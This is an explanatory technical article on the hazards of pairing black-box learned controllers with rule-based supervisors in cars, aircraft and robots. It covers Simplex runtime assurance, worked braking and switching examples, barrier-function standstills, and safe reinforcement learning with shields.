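# Hazards of combining black-box AI with interpretable systems in safety-critical operations

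## What is combined, and what counts as an interaction hazard

Cars, medical devices and industrial robots increasingly combine software that learns its behaviour from data with rules that engineers write and can check line by line. Nobody can tell by inspecting the learned part why it produced a given answer. Engineers join the two to get the skill of the learned part and the checkability of the rules. The combination can endanger people even when both parts work as their makers intended. It can also make it hard to intervene while the machine is acting, or to establish afterwards why it acted as it did.

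### The terms

A black-box model is one whose path from input to output people cannot follow, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. A neural network that turns camera images into a steering path is too complex to follow, and even a one-line risk formula is a black box to outsiders if it is confidential. An interpretable system is one whose decision steps a trained person can read and reproduce. One example is the rule "brake if the gap ahead is shorter than the stopping distance", because anyone who has the two distances can work out whether the car should have braked.

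An operation is safety-critical if an error in it can kill or injure people or destroy property. Driving across a junction is safety-critical, unlike choosing music for the driver. An audit examines, before or after the event, why a system acts as it does and whether it is allowed to. For example, when a car brakes hard on an empty road, an auditor wants to know which component triggered the braking and which rule permitted it.

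The operator is the person responsible for watching a running system, and operator intervention is stopping, overriding or redirecting it. For example, the car magazine Jalopnik's *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training* describes a car that detected a stop sign that did not exist and stopped in the middle of a San Francisco street. The reviewer, whose trip Mercedes paid for, was at the wheel and drove on without switching the system off.

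### Why engineers join the two

Learned components do things that nobody has managed to write rules for. Formally verifying a vision system would require specifying what it means for an image to contain a car, and it is not clear how to do that, according to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). Developers use training examples instead of a specification. Learned vision systems are useful but often wrong. They do worse on rare cases than on common ones, and they pick up accidental regularities, such as the snow in the background that one system relied on to tell bears from dogs. Mathematical proofs of robustness exist for narrow classes of disturbance but do not scale to large networks, so engineers rely on testing instead.

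Rule-based components have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Each can have a written functional specification, and engineers can trace every requirement to code and check that code with a model checker, a program that searches the possible states for violations. But new kinds of vehicle and obstacle keep appearing on streets, and no list of rules covers them all. Designers therefore combine rules with black-box AI, although some researchers reject this approach and would use only interpretable models where lives are at stake.

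According to the National Academies, designers choose an accuracy target for a learned component by weighing the cost of more data against the component's error rate and the cost of handling its errors elsewhere in the design. The design therefore relies from the start on some other part to handle the learned component's errors, and whether that part can do so depends on how the parts connect.

### Four ways of joining them, and who has the last word

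A learned model can estimate concepts, which are human-named variables such as "pedestrian present", for rules to use. Many self-driving cars follow this pattern at least in part. In the typical architecture that the National Academies describe, eight separate vision components feed modules that fuse the data and locate the car, and a planner then works out a path. The planner may also be learned. If it isn't, readable logic determines every movement, but it still depends on the learned components' estimates. A rule to stop for pedestrians won't stop the car if the model wrongly sets "pedestrian present" to false, and the rule has no way to detect the error. Similarly, if a rule confines a car to clear weather and a learned detector decides what counts as fog, the rule will be misapplied whenever the detector is wrong.

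Rules can also supervise a learned controller, a trained model that proposes a machine's actions. The rule-based supervisor has final authority and checks each proposal, which it can change, block or replace. In many designs it can also hand control to a simpler fallback controller that engineers have verified. The reason for building systems this way, according to *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022), is that training makes unsafe output less likely but never rules it out, so engineers should expect the model to fail and focus their scrutiny on the safeguards around it.

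Sometimes both parts advise the same person and neither controls anything. Suppose a learned model flags a hospital patient as likely to deteriorate, while a points score that nurses add up from pulse, temperature and blood pressure comes out normal. The doctor has final authority, but Dobbe cites work suggesting that required human oversight can decay into rubber-stamping, with frontline staff blamed for failures they had little control over. He also notes that a human controller needs a mental model of the automation as well as of the process. To weigh the two conflicting results, the doctor would need some idea of when each tool goes wrong, which is hard to form about a black box.

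A router, finally, sends some cases to the rules and the rest to the black box. It judges the situation and picks the part that will act, whereas a supervisor judges an action that has already been proposed. The chosen part has authority over the individual case, though the router and whoever set its threshold control which part is chosen. A router that works by detecting unfamiliar situations is known to miss some of them. A network learns only the features that its training task required, as the National Academies explain, so a new object that differs in some other respect will register as familiar. Engineers cannot fully test for this before deployment, because they would need a representative sample of situations that nobody anticipated.

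Real machines nest these arrangements. A supervisor that relies on learned perception is also a set of rules that takes learned concepts as input, so its final decisions are reliable only when those concepts are correct.

### Reliable parts, unsafe whole

"Interaction hazard" has no settled definition in the literature. A workable one can start from Nancy Leveson, whose work on system safety Dobbe applies to AI. She defines a hazard as a system state that, together with the worst surrounding conditions, will lead to an accident. This definition separates states the system should never be in, which designers can influence, from conditions in the environment. An interaction hazard is then a dangerous state that components produce by how they act on each other, even if each works as designed.

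This is possible because, as Leveson writes in the first of her lessons, "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety." Reliability measures how often a part meets its specification, while safety is a property of the whole system, including the people in it and the place where it runs.

In a hypothetical case, a learned controller pulls a car into the oncoming lane to pass a cyclist and then proposes to steer back. A rule-based supervisor blocks any steering towards a road user less than two metres to the side. The cyclist speeds up and stays level with the car, so the supervisor blocks the return, as its rule requires. The controller, whose training never included a blocked return, keeps proposing the same movement instead of braking. The car stays in the oncoming lane because the controller proposes no way back that the supervisor allows. This is a hazard even if no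 truck comes and no accident follows.

Leveson traces many accidents to a mismatch between the process and the controller's model of it. It can cause a wrong action, a missing action, an action at the wrong time, or one that stops too soon or goes on too long. When two controllers share a machine, each is part of the process the other has to deal with. In the cyclist case, the supervisor's rule has no term for being in the oncoming lane, and the controller was trained without the supervisor. The result is a missing action, since neither system brakes.

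A component failure can be fixed by repairing the component. If the car had hit the cyclist because its camera went dark, an engineer could remove the danger by restoring the camera to its specification. In the invented case every component already meets its specification, so an engineer has to change the rule, the training or the connection between them.

Inaccuracy alone is not an interaction hazard, but it can become one. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses one person in a thousand, as its designers expected, and the planner slows down whenever the detector is unsure. The misses still matter, but the design accounts for them. They become an interaction hazard if the connection drops the probability and passes on only "yes" or "no". The detector is as accurate as before, but the planner now drives at full speed even when the detector is unsure. This is one reason the National Academies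 want learned components to report calibrated uncertainty, meaning that 99 percent of the things they call 99 percent likely turn out to be true.

Goals can conflict within a single component. A manufacturer that tunes its brakes to be gentle gives up some caution for comfort, and any danger comes from that choice. In the cyclist case, no goals conflict, because both parts are meant to keep the car from hitting anyone.

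These distinctions are less firm than they look, because they depend on what each part was supposed to do. In May 2016 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot failed to brake for a tractor-trailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the driver died. The US National Transportation Safety Board, as Dobbe quotes it, found that the system "was not designed to, and could not, identify the truck", and that the design let the driver rely on it too much. By that account, the automation worked as designed, and the danger came from how the car and driver worked together. Dobbe calls the vision system faulty. Both descriptions are defensible, depending on the standard applied to the component. The problem is worse with learned components, because their specification is a set of examples and is always incomplete. Saying that neither part was broken can sometimes mean only that nobody had specified what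 the learned part should do in that situation. Investigators may also find several of these causes in one event, as in the 2018 Tempe crash, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian.

### A current example: NVIDIA's two stacks

The chip maker NVIDIA supplies Mercedes-Benz with driving software called DRIVE AV, starting with the CLA model. NVIDIA describes two complete sets of driving software, or stacks, that run in parallel. An end-to-end stack, in which learned models handle everything from sensor data to a planned path, does the core driving. A "classical safety stack" adds redundancy and guardrails. The classical stack is probably not entirely rule-based, because NVIDIA says it includes perception, and camera perception normally relies on learned models.

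NVIDIA, which sells the system, says the design makes cars "predictable, verifiable and resilient". It points to the CLA's five-star rating from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, and to certificates for its development processes. Neither is a test of what happens when the two stacks disagree. The newsletter Turing Post points out that the brand name "Halos" can mean the classical stack alone or NVIDIA's whole safety programme, from hardware to inspection. A Halos certificate therefore may not cover the part that overrules the learned model.

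Public accounts also differ on which part that is. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, described a router, a "policy and safety evaluator" that returns control to the simpler rules-based system when confidence is low, according to TechInformed's *CES 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang unveils autonomous vehicle and robotics push* (2026). RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) reports instead that the car picks the safest and most comfortable path, and that this is usually the AI's, a remark it credits to NVIDIA's Sarah Tariq. Spyrosoft's *NVIDIA's L2++ to L4 strategy*, a software vendor's blog post, also describes both stacks proposing paths to an arbiter, and adds a mathematically defined outer limit. The last two are weak sources, but the difference affects what an auditor would need after a crash, which is the confidence value at the moment of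 switching in Huang's version, or both paths and the weight given to comfort in the arbiter version.

The driver supervises the whole system. It is Level 2 on the industry's scale, so the driver remains responsible and must be ready to take over at any time. Infobae's *Mercedes-Benz lanzará en 2027 un asistente de conducción* (2026) reports that selected customers in California, Stuttgart and Munich get early access from December 2026, and that the city-driving function goes on general sale in Germany and the United States in the first half of 2027. Mercedes says it is already available in China.

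It is harder to establish which learned model runs in the car than the publicity suggests. In January 2026 Huang announced the CLA as the first passenger car featuring Alpamayo, NVIDIA's family of driving models that write out their reasoning. The launch text, carried the same week in IT-Online's *Nvidia’s Alpamayo family accelerates reasoning-based autonomous vehicle development* (2026), described the models as teachers for training smaller ones, "rather than running directly in-vehicle". NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, a fact sheet of August 2026, describes the published models the same way. It gives late 2026 or early 2027 as the approximate date for the first production cars with smaller models distilled from them, and does not list Mercedes among the organisations connected with Alpamayo. Alpamayo 2 Edge, a model with 2 billion parameters, followed in November. It does run on board, according to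 NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), but it is designed for a computer called DRIVE AGX Thor. The Mercedes computer performs 254 trillion operations per second, far below what NVIDIA quotes for Thor (in a different number format, so the comparison is rough), and RoboHorizon names an Orin chip instead. The CLA most likely runs an end-to-end NVIDIA network that is neither a published Alpamayo teacher nor Alpamayo 2 Edge. It is unclear whether NVIDIA distilled that network from an Alpamayo model.

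Alpamayo is still a black box by the definition above, although NVIDIA promotes its written reasoning as a move beyond "black-box" path planning. A separate component generates the path from the network's internal representation, and a person cannot recompute the path from the written explanation alone. The explanation and the action can also disagree. NVIDIA reports that further training improved the consistency between them by 37 percent. Alpamayo 2 Edge writes its reasoning only when needed, to save computation, so an auditor may find no explanation for a routine stretch of road.

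## Mathematical analysis: what a rule-based supervisor can guarantee

The NVIDIA case does not show what happens when readable logic overrides a learned controller. For one version of that arrangement, control engineers can prove that, under stated assumptions, the machine stays safe whatever the learned controller outputs, even if nobody understands how that controller works. The value of the guarantee therefore depends on whether a real machine meets the assumptions.

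### The Simplex architecture

The arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) argues that it is becoming more important because advanced controllers now use unverified algorithms such as machine learning. It runs as a loop, many times a second:

1. The learned controller proposes an action, such as a steering angle and an acceleration.
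2. The monitor works out where the machine would be after one step of that action.
3. If the fallback controller could still keep the machine safe from there, the switch lets the action through. If not, the fallback controller takes over.
4. Once the machine is well inside the safe region again, the switch may hand control back.

The rule-based supervisor consists of the monitor and the switch. The learned controller may be complex and adaptive and doesn't have to provide any guarantees, according to *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025). The fallback controller has to stabilise the machine and keep it safe, possibly with lower performance.

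The check in step 3 is stricter than asking whether anything bad has happened yet. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit the wall, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. Engineers therefore distinguish admissible states, in which the machine currently breaks no safety constraint, from recoverable ones. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) defines a state as recoverable if the fallback controller can start from it and keep every future state admissible. For a car at speed v that can brake at a rate a, with a wall d metres ahead, the state is recoverable if v² ≤ 2ad. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) and a braking rate of 6 m/s², the car needs 33.3 m to stop.

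If the machine is in a recoverable state at the start of a control cycle, there are two cases. Either the monitor has checked that the proposed action leads to another recoverable state, or the fallback controller acts, and it never leaves the recoverable states once it starts in them. The next state is recoverable in both cases, so the same argument applies to every later cycle. The proof doesn't depend on the learned controller's quality. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) proves safety even when the planner that prepares the backup manoeuvres is unverified. Its proof requires only that the decision module start with a command sequence that guarantees future safety and accept only such sequences afterwards.

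The primary controller may even be a person. In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues recount that a supervisor called Auto GCAS (Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System) detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The supervisor did not need a model of what was wrong with the pilot to do this.

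The guarantee has five main assumptions:

- The machine starts in a recoverable state.
- The supervisor knows the true state. The proof treats distance and speed as given numbers, although in a car a learned model may estimate them.
- The machine behaves as its model predicts. Guarantees derived from a model become invalid when the real system deviates from it significantly, as Hobbs and colleagues point out. An icy road is enough.
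- The monitor and the fallback controller run correctly in every cycle. An operating-system fault that crashes either one removes the protection.
- The constraints cover everything that can do harm. The engineers of Auto GCAS had to write extra rules to keep it from pulling up during landings and aerial refuelling.

The invented cyclist case in the previous section broke the last of these, since no rule mentioned the oncoming lane.

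### A braking example

A supervisor with a single rule might command full braking when the measured distance to an obstacle is at most v²/(2a) + vτ, where v is the car's speed and a is its deceleration under full braking. The first term is the braking distance, and the second is the distance the car covers during the delay τ before the brakes take effect. With v = 20 m/s, a = 6 m/s² and τ = 0.5 s, the threshold is 33.3 + 10 = 43.3 m. If all three numbers and the measurement are right, the car stops by the time it reaches the obstacle.

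Now suppose a learned model overestimates the distance by 15 percent. When the supervisor receives an estimate of 43.3 m, the true distance is 43.3/1.15 = 37.7 m. The car travels 10 m before the brakes take effect, which leaves 27.7 m for braking. The square of the impact speed is v² − 2a × 27.7 = 400 − 332 = 68, so the car hits the obstacle at about 8.2 m/s, or 30 km/h, even though the rule is correct and the supervisor followed it.

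An auditor who later reads the car's log will find that braking began at a recorded 43.3 m, as the rule requires. The log cannot reveal the error because it records the same measurement the supervisor used. The auditor needs a second source for the distance, such as a radar trace or skid marks.

If engineers know that readings are never more than 15 percent too high, they can raise the rule's threshold to 1.15 × 43.3 = 49.8 m. The car then stops in time even in the worst case. When the reading is accurate, it brakes 6.5 m earlier than necessary, and when the reading is 15 percent too low, it brakes at 58.6 m. This change makes the ride somewhat less smooth, and it requires somebody to establish the 15 percent bound for a model that nobody can interpret.

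### Missed detections, false alarms and delay

A monitor can fail in ways other than misreading a distance. The table applies the same formula to some of these, assuming the monitor checks ten times a second.

| What goes wrong | True distance when braking is triggered | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.3 m | 0 |
| The model reads distances 15% too high | 37.7 m | 8.2 m/s |
| The monitor misses the obstacle for three cycles | 37.3 m | 8.5 m/s |
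| The monitor waits one cycle for confirmation | 41.3 m | 4.9 m/s |
| The brakes deliver 5 m/s² instead of 6 | 43.3 m | 8.2 m/s |

A missed detection thus has the same effect as a delay, and every tenth of a second uses up 2 m. Successive images of the same pedestrian in the same light are nearly identical, so a network that misses the pedestrian in one image is likely to do so in the next. If the monitor misses one obstacle in a hundred, three misses in a row are therefore far more likely than the one in a million obtained by multiplying the probabilities as if the misses were independent.

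Designers can allow for a known delay. According to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), they commonly do this by shrinking the recoverable region by a margin that depends on how fast the state can change and how long a cycle lasts. In the braking example, the gap closes at 20 m/s and a cycle lasts 0.1 s, so the margin is 2 m. The computation can be fast. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) report a worst case of 4.13 milliseconds for the decision module of their path-tracking robot, less than a tenth of its control period. They warn, though, that supervisors that compute all possible futures during operation may not finish in time, leaving the machine without a check when it needs one.

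A monitor that brakes on every detection will also brake for false alarms. At ten checks a second, it makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in 100,000 wrongly reports an obstacle, the car brakes hard for no reason about once every three hours. Requiring two detections in a row would remove most of these false alarms, but would result in the 4.9 m/s shown in the table. Uber built a longer delay of this kind into the test car involved in the Tempe crash.

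How many false alarms and missed detections to accept depends on what the machine does. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with a lift door. A door that reopens for nobody is a nuisance, so its designers can tolerate many false alarms to avoid crushing anyone. The Auto GCAS engineers ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. This ranking put the system's main purpose last, but it proved critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up" would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. A false alarm can therefore cause a missed detection later if a pilot responds by turning the system off, and no theorem about the supervisor covers that decision.

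To measure how late the system could act, engineers in a 1995 study had pilots fly towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The engineers concluded that a recovery is nuisance-free if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. The supervisor has to act inside that window, so an error of about a second in its terrain data or position matters a great deal. For low flying, pilots can choose a mode with smaller safety buffers, which gives up some protection for fewer interruptions.

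### When the two controllers keep switching

If a supervisor returns control to the learned controller as soon as the danger condition ends, it may have to take over again at once. Suppose that, under the braking rule, the brakes act immediately instead of after the half second the rule allows. After 0.1 s of braking, the car has slowed to 19.4 m/s and the gap is 41.4 m, but the threshold at this lower speed is only 41.1 m. The rule no longer applies, so the supervisor releases the brakes and the learned controller may accelerate. Engineers call this repeated switching chatter. It wears out actuators, makes the ride unpleasant, and would confuse a driver following behind.

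Repeated switching can also do something worse, which is to make a machine unstable although each controller alone is stable. A textbook example has two errors, x and y, which both controllers should bring to zero:

- Controller A produces dx/dt = −x + 10y and dy/dt = −100x − y.
- Controller B produces dx/dt = −x + 100y and dy/dt = −10x − y.

Used alone, either A or B makes the errors spiral in to zero, but the spirals are flattened ovals. Under A the oval is about 3.2 times as tall as it is wide, and under B it is 3.2 times as wide as it is tall. If the state starts at x = 1, y = 0 and A runs for a quarter turn, which takes 0.05 s, the state moves to x = 0, y = −3.0. Another quarter turn under B takes it to x = −9.1, y = 0. Each switch happens when the state is at the far end of one oval, and the other oval starts from there. After one full turn, which takes 0.2 s, the error is 82 times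 its original size.

Jäger and colleagues describe two ways to keep a switched system stable. Engineers can prove that a suitable measure of the system's energy falls at every switch, or they can enforce a minimum dwell time between switches so that the energy has time to dissipate. In the example, a controller that runs for t seconds multiplies the error by at most 3.2e⁻ᵗ, so the error shrinks from one switch to the next if each controller runs for longer than 1.15 s.

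A safety supervisor can apply that rule only in part. It must be free to take control from the learned controller at any moment, so it can impose a minimum time only on the fallback controller. If that minimum is T seconds, one spell of each controller multiplies the error by at most 10e⁻ᵀ, so T must exceed 2.3 s to guarantee that the error shrinks. Hobbs and colleagues call a supervisor latched if it holds the fallback in place until some release condition is met. Auto GCAS, for example, holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. Holding the fallback in place makes false alarms more harmful. If the fallback is full braking at 6 m/s², a hold of 2.3 s slows a car in moving traffic from 20 m/s to about 6 m/s.

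In a correct Simplex design, the growing oscillation could not leave the recoverable region, because the fallback controller would take over at the edge and keep control for as long as necessary. The machine would lurch inside the region without settling. Designs that switch based on some other signal lack this guarantee. A router that returns control to the rules when the learned model's confidence drops, which is how Nvidia's Huang described the Mercedes system, could in principle switch at the wrong moments, because confidence has no fixed relation to whether the state is recoverable. There is no public evidence that the Mercedes system mistimes its switches in this way.

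### Standstills that neither part intends

A safety filter avoids abrupt handovers by changing the learned controller's action as little as possible. Many filters use a control barrier function, a function h of the machine's state that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter requires dh/dt ≥ −αh for some positive constant α, so h can fall quickly far from the edge but cannot fall at all at the edge. Among the actions that meet this condition, the filter chooses the one closest to the learned controller's action.

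A round obstacle of radius 1 is centred at the origin, a robot is at (−1, 0), and its goal is at (3, 0). The controller sets the robot's velocity directly and requests (4, 0), straight towards the goal. With h = x² + y² − 1, the robot is on the obstacle's edge, where h = 0. The rate of change of h there is −2 times the x component of the velocity, so the filter allows only velocities whose x component is zero or less. The nearest such velocity to (4, 0) is (0, 0), so the robot stops. In the next cycle the controller makes the same request, and the filter again cuts it to zero.

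If the robot's log records only the final command, an auditor will see a zero, just as they would if the robot had arrived. The auditor can identify the cause only if the log also records the request.

*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a robot that can move freely in every direction, a filter creates a standstill at exactly those points on the edge where the unfiltered velocity points straight into the obstacle. The result doesn't depend on α or on which barrier function describes the obstacle, so engineers can't remove the standstill by tuning the filter. The paper also shows that a single bounded obstacle in the plane always produces an odd number of standstills, and therefore at least one. If each is either attracting or a saddle (a point that a machine leaves after the slightest sideways push), there is always one more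 saddle than there are attracting standstills.

The example above has one standstill, a saddle at (−1, 0), and in practice noise would free a robot stuck there. A robot that touches the obstacle a millimetre to one side of that point slides round the circle, covering a quarter of it in about 2.5 s if the requested speed in metres per second equals the remaining distance in metres.

The robot gets stuck from many more starting points if the controller corrects sideways errors six times as strongly as forward ones, as a lane-following controller might, so that it requests (3 − x, −6y). There are now three standstills. Two are new saddles at (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8), where the request points exactly at the obstacle's centre. The third, at (−1, 0), becomes attracting, so a robot that meets the obstacle anywhere within 53 degrees of it slides back to it and stays. The filter is unchanged,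 and without the obstacle the new controller would still reach the goal from anywhere.

Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, had already found such traps in a related design that uses one optimisation both to reach the goal and to avoid the obstacle. In their simulation, even a robot that started well away from the obstacle never reached the goal. They derived a condition that compares the curvatures of the obstacle and the controller's objective, and removed the trap by letting the optimisation rotate the objective near the obstacle. For the same family of designs, *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) shows how to choose a parameter to remove the unwanted standstills or confine them near the goal.

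Mestres and colleagues construct a three-dimensional case in which the filtered system, instead of standing still, circles forever on the surface of a ball-shaped obstacle, and no choice of barrier function prevents it. They also show that every linear system with fewer inputs than state variables has some safe region in which, from certain starting points, the state grows without limit while obeying the constraint. In two dimensions, however, a steep enough α rules out endless circling.

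Blending the two controllers' commands instead of filtering them has a similar weakness. Jäger and colleagues note that a weighted average can create unintended resting points or make the two commands cancel out. If the learned controller steers left around an obstacle and the fallback controller steers right, the average can steer straight toward it.

Engineers can calculate where the traps are for an ordinary controller. With a learned controller, the traps depend on the model's output at each point of the edge. Engineers can't determine that output by inspecting the network, so they have to evaluate it point by point, in a space with many more than two dimensions. The theorems also assume that the unfiltered controller reaches its goal from anywhere, which is seldom provable for a neural network. The supervisor's guarantee against collision therefore holds even if nobody understands the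 learned controller, but engineers need to understand it to predict where the pair will get stuck.

The usual remedy is to plan further ahead. *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* (2025), whose filter steers walking robots around moving obstacles, describes such deadlocks as a limitation of all filters that don't predict, and recommends adding a navigation layer that keeps the machine away from places where they arise. Training the controller together with the filter can also help. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026), joint training removed a standstill at a round obstacle that drew in nearby trajectories, apparently leaving only an unstable one.

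Whether a standstill is dangerous depends on where it happens, but under the constraint "do not touch the obstacle", a stopped car counts as safe both in a parking bay and on a railway crossing. The standstill on the crossing is an interaction hazard, as defined in the previous section, because the filter and the controller both worked as designed.

### Do learned components lack what safe composition needs?

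*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) makes a more general argument against relying on such combinations. It starts from the way engineers build any large system. They divide it into components and give each a specification, which determines whether an output is correct for a given input. In principle, if every component is correct, so is the whole system. If something goes wrong, engineers can find the component that violated its specification. Fixing that component never makes the system less correct, though it may expose other existing bugs.

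Learned components have no specification, only training examples. Engineers judge a model by how often it is right on a sample and expect some errors. As Kästner and colleagues put it, this kind of accuracy "does not compose nicely". Combining two correct components gives a correct pair, but if each is only 95 percent accurate, the pair's accuracy depends on when each is wrong and how the other handles the error.

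Kästner and colleagues take their evidence from an image-captioning system that an earlier team had studied. One model lists the objects in a picture, a second writes candidate sentences, and a third picks the best. For one picture the system wrote "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer", although there was no computer. When researchers corrected the list of objects by hand, the caption got worse and included a person who wasn't there, probably because the sentence model rated glasses as more plausible on a person than on a bear. Nobody could say which component caused the error. Captioning pictures is very different from driving a car, but Kästner and colleagues point out that Baidu's Apollo driving system contained 18 learned models.

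The same thing can happen with a readable rule. Suppose the brakes take 0.8 s to engage, but the rule still allows only 0.5 s. A distance model that reads 15 percent too low hides the mistake, because the car starts braking at a true distance of 51 m and needs 49.3 m to stop. If engineers then install a perfectly accurate model, braking starts at 43.3 m and the car hits the obstacle at 8.5 m/s. An engineer can find this fault quickly, however, because the rule contains the figure 0.5 s and anybody can compare it with the brakes' actual delay. The captioning system has no such number to check, so readable parts still have a real advantage.

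Kästner and colleagues acknowledge that most ordinary software also has informal or incomplete specifications, and that its components also interact in unforeseen ways. Their standard example is a telephone network in which call forwarding and call waiting both try to handle the same call on a busy line. In their view, machine learning makes an old problem worse but does not create a new one. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues are more pessimistic about the components. They argue that failures of learned models are too easy to find for anyone to expect a perfect model in a real application. They propose statistical guarantees, together with an analysis of the whole system.

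The obvious reply, from the Simplex theorem, is that a supervisor needs no specification of the controller it oversees. Hobbs and colleagues stress that checking the supervisor doesn't get harder as the learned controller grows more complex, and that engineers needn't repeat the check when they retrain the controller. The reply succeeds for this one pairing because, if the assumptions hold, a learned controller that proposes nonsense can't cause the accident that the supervisor guards against.

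The argument fails when the learned component supplies the supervisor's measurements. In the braking example, the repair depended on the statement "readings are never more than 15 percent too high". That is a specification of a learned model, and the argument's premise is that learned models lack one. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) suggest attaching a contract to each learned component. The contract would record the conditions under which the component should work and how uncertain its output is, and the component would report "unknown" when those conditions fail. They say that such contracts are not formal guarantees by themselves and that their bounds are likely to be statistical. At ten readings a second, a bound that holds for 99.9 percent of readings allows 36 violations an hour, though most would occur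 with no obstacle near. The supervisor's proof covers only the readings within the bound.

The reply also leaves out usefulness. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* acknowledges that a supervisor that rejects every proposal is perfectly safe. Its second theorem therefore gives conditions under which the learned controller keeps control throughout. One is that every command the controller issues is recoverable, which is again a specification of the learned controller. If the controller often violates this condition, the machine spends much of its time under the fallback, and people may be tempted to loosen the rules or switch the supervisor off.

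The theorem for one supervisor does not automatically extend to several. Suppose one rule demands braking at 6 m/s² to avoid a stopped car, and another limits braking to 3 m/s² because a truck is close behind. Each rule may be proved correct separately, but no action satisfies both. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) derives conditions under which a filter with several constraints still has a solution, and conditions under which standstills appear. The component-based version of Simplex requires a specification of what each component assumes about the others and what it guarantees in return. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) describes the same difficulty in telephone networks, where one controller raises throughput while another saves energy, and each decision is reasonable until the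 other changes the conditions under which it was approved.

Kästner and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how to resolve unforeseen conflicts. For instance, when several parts of a car propose different speeds, the car can always use the lowest. This rule gives a consistent answer without any specification of the parts. The lowest speed is usually the safe choice, but it can cause a rear-end collision when a truck is close behind.

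## Simulation experiments: learned controllers under rule-based supervision

The proofs in the previous section take the learned controller as given. But developers often train it with the rule-based supervisor running, which affects what the controller learns. Experiments, mostly in simulation, suggest that training with the supervisor is safer and often faster. There is much less evidence on what happens when someone later changes the supervisor or switches it off.

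### How a supervisor changes what a controller learns

In reinforcement learning, a controller tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually learns to choose those with higher rewards. If a supervisor alters an action, the reward reflects the altered action, and the developer has to decide whether to credit it to that action or to the one the controller originally chose.

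Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a parked truck 34 m ahead, and can brake at up to 6 m/s². The supervisor checks ten times a second that full braking would still avoid the truck. If the brakes act at once, the car has to brake at about 4 m/s² or harder for the next tenth of a second, but the learned controller proposes to hold its speed. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three ways of preventing this:

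- Blocking, which they call masking, limits the controller's choice to the allowed actions. Here it can choose any braking rate between 4 and 6 m/s², but cannot propose to hold its speed.
- Replacement swaps the proposal for a safe action, which may be a random one from the allowed range or the fallback controller's action, here full braking.
- Projection executes the allowed action closest to the proposal, here braking at 4 m/s².

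Projection interferes least in the current cycle but leaves the fewest options for the next one. After 0.1 s of braking at 4 m/s², only full braking can still avoid the truck. If the supervisor had replaced the proposal with full braking, about 4 m/s² would still be enough in the next cycle. Krasowski and colleagues saw this effect in experiments, where a few unsafe proposals in a row quickly shrank the range of allowed actions.

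In this example, the supervisor has projected the proposal, braking at 4 m/s² earned 8 points, and the developer may deduct 3 points for a correction. The table shows what the controller learns under each way of giving credit. The methods in the last four rows can also be used when the supervisor replaces the proposal.

| Arrangement | What the controller records | How holding speed now looks |
|---|---|---|
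| Blocking | The braking rate it chose earned its own reward | Unknown, since it never tried it |
| Credit to the proposal | Holding speed earned 8 | As good as braking |
| Credit to the proposal, minus a penalty | Holding speed earned 5 | Worse than braking |
| Credit to the executed action | Braking at 4 m/s² earned 8 | Unknown |
| Both of the last two | Holding speed earned 5, braking earned 8 | Worse than braking |

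In the second row, the controller does not need to learn to brake, because the supervisor brakes whenever necessary. Without the supervisor, the same controller might hold its speed, and a tenth of a second later it could no longer avoid the truck. Where the table entry is "unknown", a neural network will generalise from other situations, including empty roads on which holding speed was right.

### What happens while the supervisor is on

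In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute the supervisor, called a shield, from a written safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. In one of their examples, a controller operates the inlet valve of a 100-litre water tank, which must neither overflow nor run dry. The valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds, and up to 2 litres a second flow in while it is open. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. A reader can check why, since three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and the level must stay below 100.

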